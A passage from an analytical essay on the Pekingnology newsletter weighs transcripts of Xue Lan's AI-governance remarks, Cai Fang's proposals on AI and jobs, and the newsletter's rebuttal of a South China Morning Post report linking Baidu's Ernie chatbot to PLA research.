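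A reader can check some of this against the transcript. Calling Xue and Zeng "officials" is loose, but both sit on a national committee. The *Post* also said that the two men "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts that were not working well enough, and Zeng mentioned only that he had once briefed the Security Council. No transcript can settle Bessent's objection, which is about who should write the rules.

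Xue's own institute published a transcript of his exchanges with Sanders two weeks after the event, as I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). It differs from the newsletter's in several places:

| Point | Pekingnology | I-AIIG |
|---|---|---|
| What people must learn to do with AI's changes | "cope with" them | "embrace" them |
| When to avoid heavy punishment | "when it may not work" | "when nudge may work" |
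| Start of Xue's answer on Chinese regulation | "China recognizes the AI risks" | Only the balance between innovation and safety |
| Joint work on safety | "protocols" | "protocols for emergencies" |
| Sanders's question before Xue's remarks on the race | What history teaches about existential crises | How to cooperate despite geopolitical rivalry |

The Tsinghua version looks like Xue's prepared notes. It contains abbreviations that nobody would say aloud, and its final question from Sanders does not appear in Pekingnology's full transcript. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* supports this reading, because it quotes Xue as describing "a global race to see who can really develop the best model". That wording matches Pekingnology's transcript almost exactly but hardly resembles the Tsinghua version.

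Pekingnology is therefore probably the better record of what Xue said in the room, except perhaps for the line about punishment. Avoiding penalties when a nudge would do is a more substantial regulatory philosophy than avoiding penalties that do not work, and it fits his call for government and companies to stop playing cat and mouse. The newsletter's version may come from a mishearing, so anyone who wants to quote the line should listen to the recording first.

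A third text from Tsinghua is the least reliable for quotation. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a news summary, reports that Xue proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk. Neither transcript contains those proposals.

Because Pekingnology printed the whole discussion, readers can also see what the speakers left out. One reader commented that nobody had mentioned the danger of political elites using AI to entrench authoritarian rule. The two guests in China would have found that hard to discuss freely, but Sanders did not ask about it either.

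### Xiao Qian and Cai Fang

Checking a text's origin sometimes shows that it is not a translation. Xiao wrote *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* in English for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and The East is Read republished it with permission. The article is about distillation, a technique for training a smaller model to approximate a larger one. Xiao argues that Washington has turned a technical and legal dispute over distillation into a national security issue, which makes a few American companies the gatekeepers of advanced AI. Because she was writing for foreign readers, the article is weaker evidence of how Chinese experts argue among themselves.

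Cai (2026), in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, was writing for Chinese officials. His article ran on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the party's main school for senior cadres. Cai is a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a post that carries a vice-minister's rank, according to the newsletter. He wants the state to steer AI towards assisting workers instead of replacing them, and to pay for lifelong training. He also proposes moving from minimum wages towards living wages, and giving all older people a basic pension that does not depend on contributions.

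The introduction says that Cai wants social security to become "markedly more universal", but it omits the qualification that begins his own sentence on the subject, "Within appropriate limits and at a measured, gradual pace". Cai's proposals are also spread across more than one article. His *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, which CSIS translated, also recommends changes to household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's official place of residence.

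Cai's article widens the range of subjects, but the people discussing AI governance come from a small circle. Xiao is vice-dean of the institute that Xue heads, and Zeng serves on Xue's committee. None of the three works for a company that builds China's leading models or for a ministry that regulates them.

### What one text can support

The *People's Daily* interview is enough to show that Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee, told the party's newspaper in July 2026 that AI must not reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers. Readers can also infer that the editors considered the warning fit to print.

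Xue gives advice, and outsiders can rarely tell which advice the leadership takes. The translation therefore does not show that China's government shares his view, still less that it would restrain Chinese companies because of it. To establish the government's position, a reader needs something the government issued, such as a regulation, a foreign ministry statement or the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks, which mentioned keeping AI under human control. Xue had said much the same in July, but the similar wording does not show that he influenced the official line or was repeating it.

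## How Western analysts and media have used it

Western podcasts and magazines have interviewed Wang, and he says major newspapers have quoted Pekingnology. An interview shows interest in Wang, and a citation may use an issue for only a single fact. Stronger evidence of influence comes from analysts who use the newsletter to decide what to believe. The clearest known case concerns a disputed January 2024 newspaper report about the Chinese technology company Baidu. There is very little public evidence that anyone working on the US-China AI talks has relied on Pekingnology.

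### Interviews and podcasts

Three outlets hosted Wang within four months in 2024, shortly before he left for Princeton. One was Bruegel, which released a podcast with him on 20 March about the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Another was The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business and politics, which published an interview with him on 26 May.

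Sinica Podcast's *Sinica Unscripted* (2024) followed on 12 July. The host called the newsletter "amazing" and asked Wang how it began, how he publishes it and what he expected from the Third Plenum, a party meeting on economic reform due that month. They also discussed Got China, a new show Wang was making with Liu Yang and Jiang Jiang.

None of the three outlets described its conversation as one about AI. The invitations are fair evidence that China specialists respect Wang, but hosts have a limited choice of guests because few people in Beijing will discuss Chinese politics in English on the record.

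In the April 2025 Pekingnology article *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, Wang, who spent eleven years at Xinhua, wrote that mainland China has failed to build a strong English-language news outlet for foreigners and probably won't do so soon. He thinks Western media naturally treat China as peripheral because their audiences care most about domestic news, and that visa restrictions make reporting harder. He therefore considers the *South China Morning Post* the world's most essential source of news on China.

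### Citations

Wang lists *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian* among the outlets that have quoted Pekingnology. He adds that the China-Britain Business Council, a trade body, placed it second among ten essential China newsletters.

He also keeps a public spreadsheet of mentions since 2021, which he built with ChatGPT's help. It covers Pekingnology, The East is Read and the editors themselves, and it includes recommendations and republished articles as well as citations, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often anyone relied on a translation. Language models sometimes invent references or attach them to the wrong page, so it is safer to check the citing article before repeating an entry.

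Citations of Pekingnology in AI policy papers seem to be rare. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists in favour of international coordination. It includes remarks by Xue Lan and Zeng Yi at the Sanders panel. Like the July version, the memo cites the YouTube recording for those remarks, not Pekingnology's transcript.

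Citing the recording is good practice, but none of the memo's other notes cites Pekingnology either. The memo cites DigiChina for China's 2017 AI plan, Concordia AI for an interview with Zeng, and the *South China Morning Post* for a warning by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. When MIRI updated the memo on 13 October, it added a passage on self-improving AI from a Chinese standards body, but not Xue's warning on the same subject in the *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology had already translated.

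This is only one memo. Officials and participants in Track II dialogue may well read the newsletter without citing it, but outsiders cannot then measure its influence on them.

### The newspaper report on Baidu

On 12 January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory was using commercial chatbots to train its own AI. The story was based on one academic paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at a People's Liberation Army university. At first the newspaper said the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its AI system and two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark, which implied that the companies were knowingly cooperating with the military.

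The next day, Baidu denied having a partnership with the university or knowing about the project, according to *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, the amended version of the South China Morning Post story. The company added that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the public version.

Investors still sold Baidu's shares, which fell in New York on Friday and by 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong on Monday 15 January, their largest drop since 2022. The Hong Kong fall cut the company's market value by HK$36 billion, or about US$4.6 billion. Daily Maverick's *Baidu denies report of military ties after shares plummet* attributes the fall to traders' fear of American sanctions. One broker told the publication that investors "sell first no matter if the news is true or not", so the size of the fall is not evidence of whether the report was accurate.

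Baidu issued a fuller denial on Monday evening, saying it provided no customised services to the military and that the researchers had used the version of Ernie open to everyone since August (TechNode, *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations*, 2024). State media took Baidu's side. *China Daily* carried the denial at 8.55 that evening (Meng, *Baidu strongly refutes rumor surrounding Ernie bot in recent reports*, 2024). The next day, experts quoted by the Global Times, a party tabloid, blamed "Western media" for stigmatising the company.

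Wang published his rebuttal, *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, in Pekingnology in the early hours of Tuesday 16 January. He has given two accounts of when the newspaper corrected its story. In the rebuttal, he says the newspaper marked the change at 6.04 pm on Monday, after the Hong Kong market had closed. In his April 2025 article, he puts the correction on Tuesday afternoon, after the rebuttal, and gives dates for Monday and Tuesday that are each off by one.

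The earlier account is more reliable because Wang wrote it within hours of the event and gave an exact time, so the rebuttal probably did not prompt the correction. In 2025 Wang also recalled that Baidu's shares rose by several per cent when trading opened on Tuesday, before falling with the rest of the market. By then investors had both the correction and Baidu's denial, so nobody can tell whether the newsletter affected the share price.

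### What the military paper contained

Wang had the practical advantage of access to the paper. OODA Loop's *Baidu sinks most since 2022 despite denying links to PLA AI* reports that a link to the paper returned an error in Hong Kong and Taiwan but still worked in mainland China. Wang's rebuttal quotes the key passages in Chinese, with English translations.

Sun's team proposed a "situation awareness agent", a program that would predict how a battle might develop. It would have parts for memory, planning, execution and evaluation, and a language model could serve as its long-term memory. The test section records just three exchanges with chatbots:

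- The researchers gave Ernie a list of Libyan and American forces and asked how the Americans would attack.
- They then asked Ernie how Libya should respond if it learned of the attack plan.
- They gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where the American and Arab units would move next.

Ernie's advice to Libya included concentrating air defences around cities such as Tripoli and Benghazi, and Wang asks why anyone needs AI for that. The newspaper's account differs from the paper on several points:

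| What the newspaper reported | What the paper contains |
|---|---|
| An experimental military AI already exists | A proposed design, which the researchers call a preliminary idea |
| The military AI gave the chatbots details of both armies | A written prompt, with no description of a working system that produced it |
| The military AI drew a detailed map | A map taken from a "classic battle case"; Wang found two identical ones in public sources |
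| The test simulated an American invasion of Libya in 2011 | Aircraft and ships from the American air strikes of 1986 |
| The models successfully predicted the next American move | Answers that the researchers found too general |

Yuxuan Jia, Wang's colleague, added a critique of the paper. Her best point is that both battles are famous, so the chatbots' training data probably included accounts of them, and a correct "prediction" might only repeat those accounts. She also objects that the researchers did not publish their full prompts or explain how they judged the answers.

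The rebuttal is convincing on the main question. The paper describes no working military system, and nothing in it suggests that Baidu or iFlyTek helped. An Associated Press story in Macau Daily Times, *Baidu denies report that its Ernie chatbot is linked to Chinese military* (2024), likewise describes researchers giving Ernie prompts about Libya, but it does not mention Pekingnology.

### Where the rebuttal goes too far

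The rebuttal's subtitle says there is "no link with PLA". That may be true of Baidu, but researchers at a PLA university did use its chatbot for military research, as Wang concedes further down. Jia also lists three other papers by members of the same team, on war-gaming and on AI agents for land combat. The team was evidently doing sustained work on military AI, even if this paper achieved little.

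Wang's argument about translation is weak. He says the newspaper mistranslated the Chinese word *quanzidong* when it wrote that the process was "completely free of human involvement", and he renders the word as "of its own volition". It literally means "fully automatic", so the newspaper's version is closer. The newspaper's real error was to read a sentence about what the researchers hoped to build as a description of something already running.

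The rebuttal contains a clearer mistranslation of its own. Jia quotes the researchers as using "a generic Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)", an older type of neural network. The Chinese sentence, printed earlier in the same post, has "LLM" (large language model) in Latin letters, so even a reader with no Chinese can spot the error. The mistake does not affect the argument, but it is awkward in an article that accuses a newspaper of misreading the same paper.

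### Who relied on the rebuttal

A group of volunteers with backgrounds in China studies maintains a long reading list on China and AI. They revised it in mid-2025 and included the rebuttal in the section on the military. They warn that Pekingnology has close ties to the party-state and therefore a vested interest in defending Baidu, but they still think the rebuttal has some merit.

The volunteers weighed the rebuttal against the report and reached a conclusion between the two. They thought the researchers wanted to develop useful military agents and tried to do so by prompting commercial models, but that this was closer to asking a chatbot for military advice than to building AI into weapons. This seems the fairest reading of the episode.

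The list links to a second Pekingnology document, a translation of a 2021 speech by Xi Jinping on science and technology, but advises newcomers to party documents to skip it. Its recommended newsletters and translation services include ChinAI, Sinocism, ChinaTalk and Concordia AI's newsletter, but not Pekingnology.

Other evidence makes the newspaper's broader suspicion look reasonable. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds evidence that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American chips. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes a 2024 paper from another PLA university on shrinking an image-processing model to run on drones. Neither shows that Baidu cooperated with the military.

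Wang writes in Pekingnology that one of its August 2021 posts prompted corrections in the opinion pages of *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. This would be stronger evidence of influence than an ordinary citation, because an editor would have had to accept the criticism. Wang does not identify the articles there, so a reader would need to find the correction notices to confirm the claim.

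### The review of nine science stories

In an April 2025 article, Wang praised the *South China Morning Post* but mainly attacked its science coverage. He reviewed nine stories from the previous year and uploaded the Chinese papers behind most of them, because few foreigners can search the subscription database that holds them. He argued that the newspaper often based a story on a single paper without asking an outside expert, and presented early research as a finished military capability.

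His main example was a report that China had unveiled a deep-sea cable cutter that "could reset the world order". The story cited depths of up to 4,000 metres, but the researchers had tested the device in a water tank. The journal promised authors a decision within five working days and charged them to publish. Pekingnology says that the story misled Bloomberg, CNN, the Mercator Institute and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A Lowy scholar took the "very public unveiling" as a signal from Beijing, although few people had noticed the researchers' paper in the month before the newspaper reported it.

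Two other cases are nearly as strong. A story about detecting the F-22, an American stealth fighter, named the aircraft 21 times, but the Chinese study never mentioned it and reported only computer simulations. Another story suggested that a whirlpool might explain an American submarine's collision on 2 October 2021, and placed a Chinese research fleet in the area "around the same time", although the fleet's observations had ended on 21 September. The newspaper also said China had just declassified the research, but the scientists had been discussing it in public for years.

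Some of Wang's complaints are less persuasive. He mocks the newspaper for calling a water cannon "AI-controlled" when, he says, it has only a camera and an algorithm. According to the paper's abstract, the system uses backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, so the label is defensible. Wang also says he worked alone, so he consulted no outside experts either. He admits he may have missed some of the newspaper's figures in the radar paper because he does not understand the subject.

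A few weeks later, the review ranked first among Pekingnology's top posts. The *South China Morning Post* does not appear to have replied publicly. It had already corrected one of the nine stories, whose original headline credited Huawei with a widely used method of encoding data.
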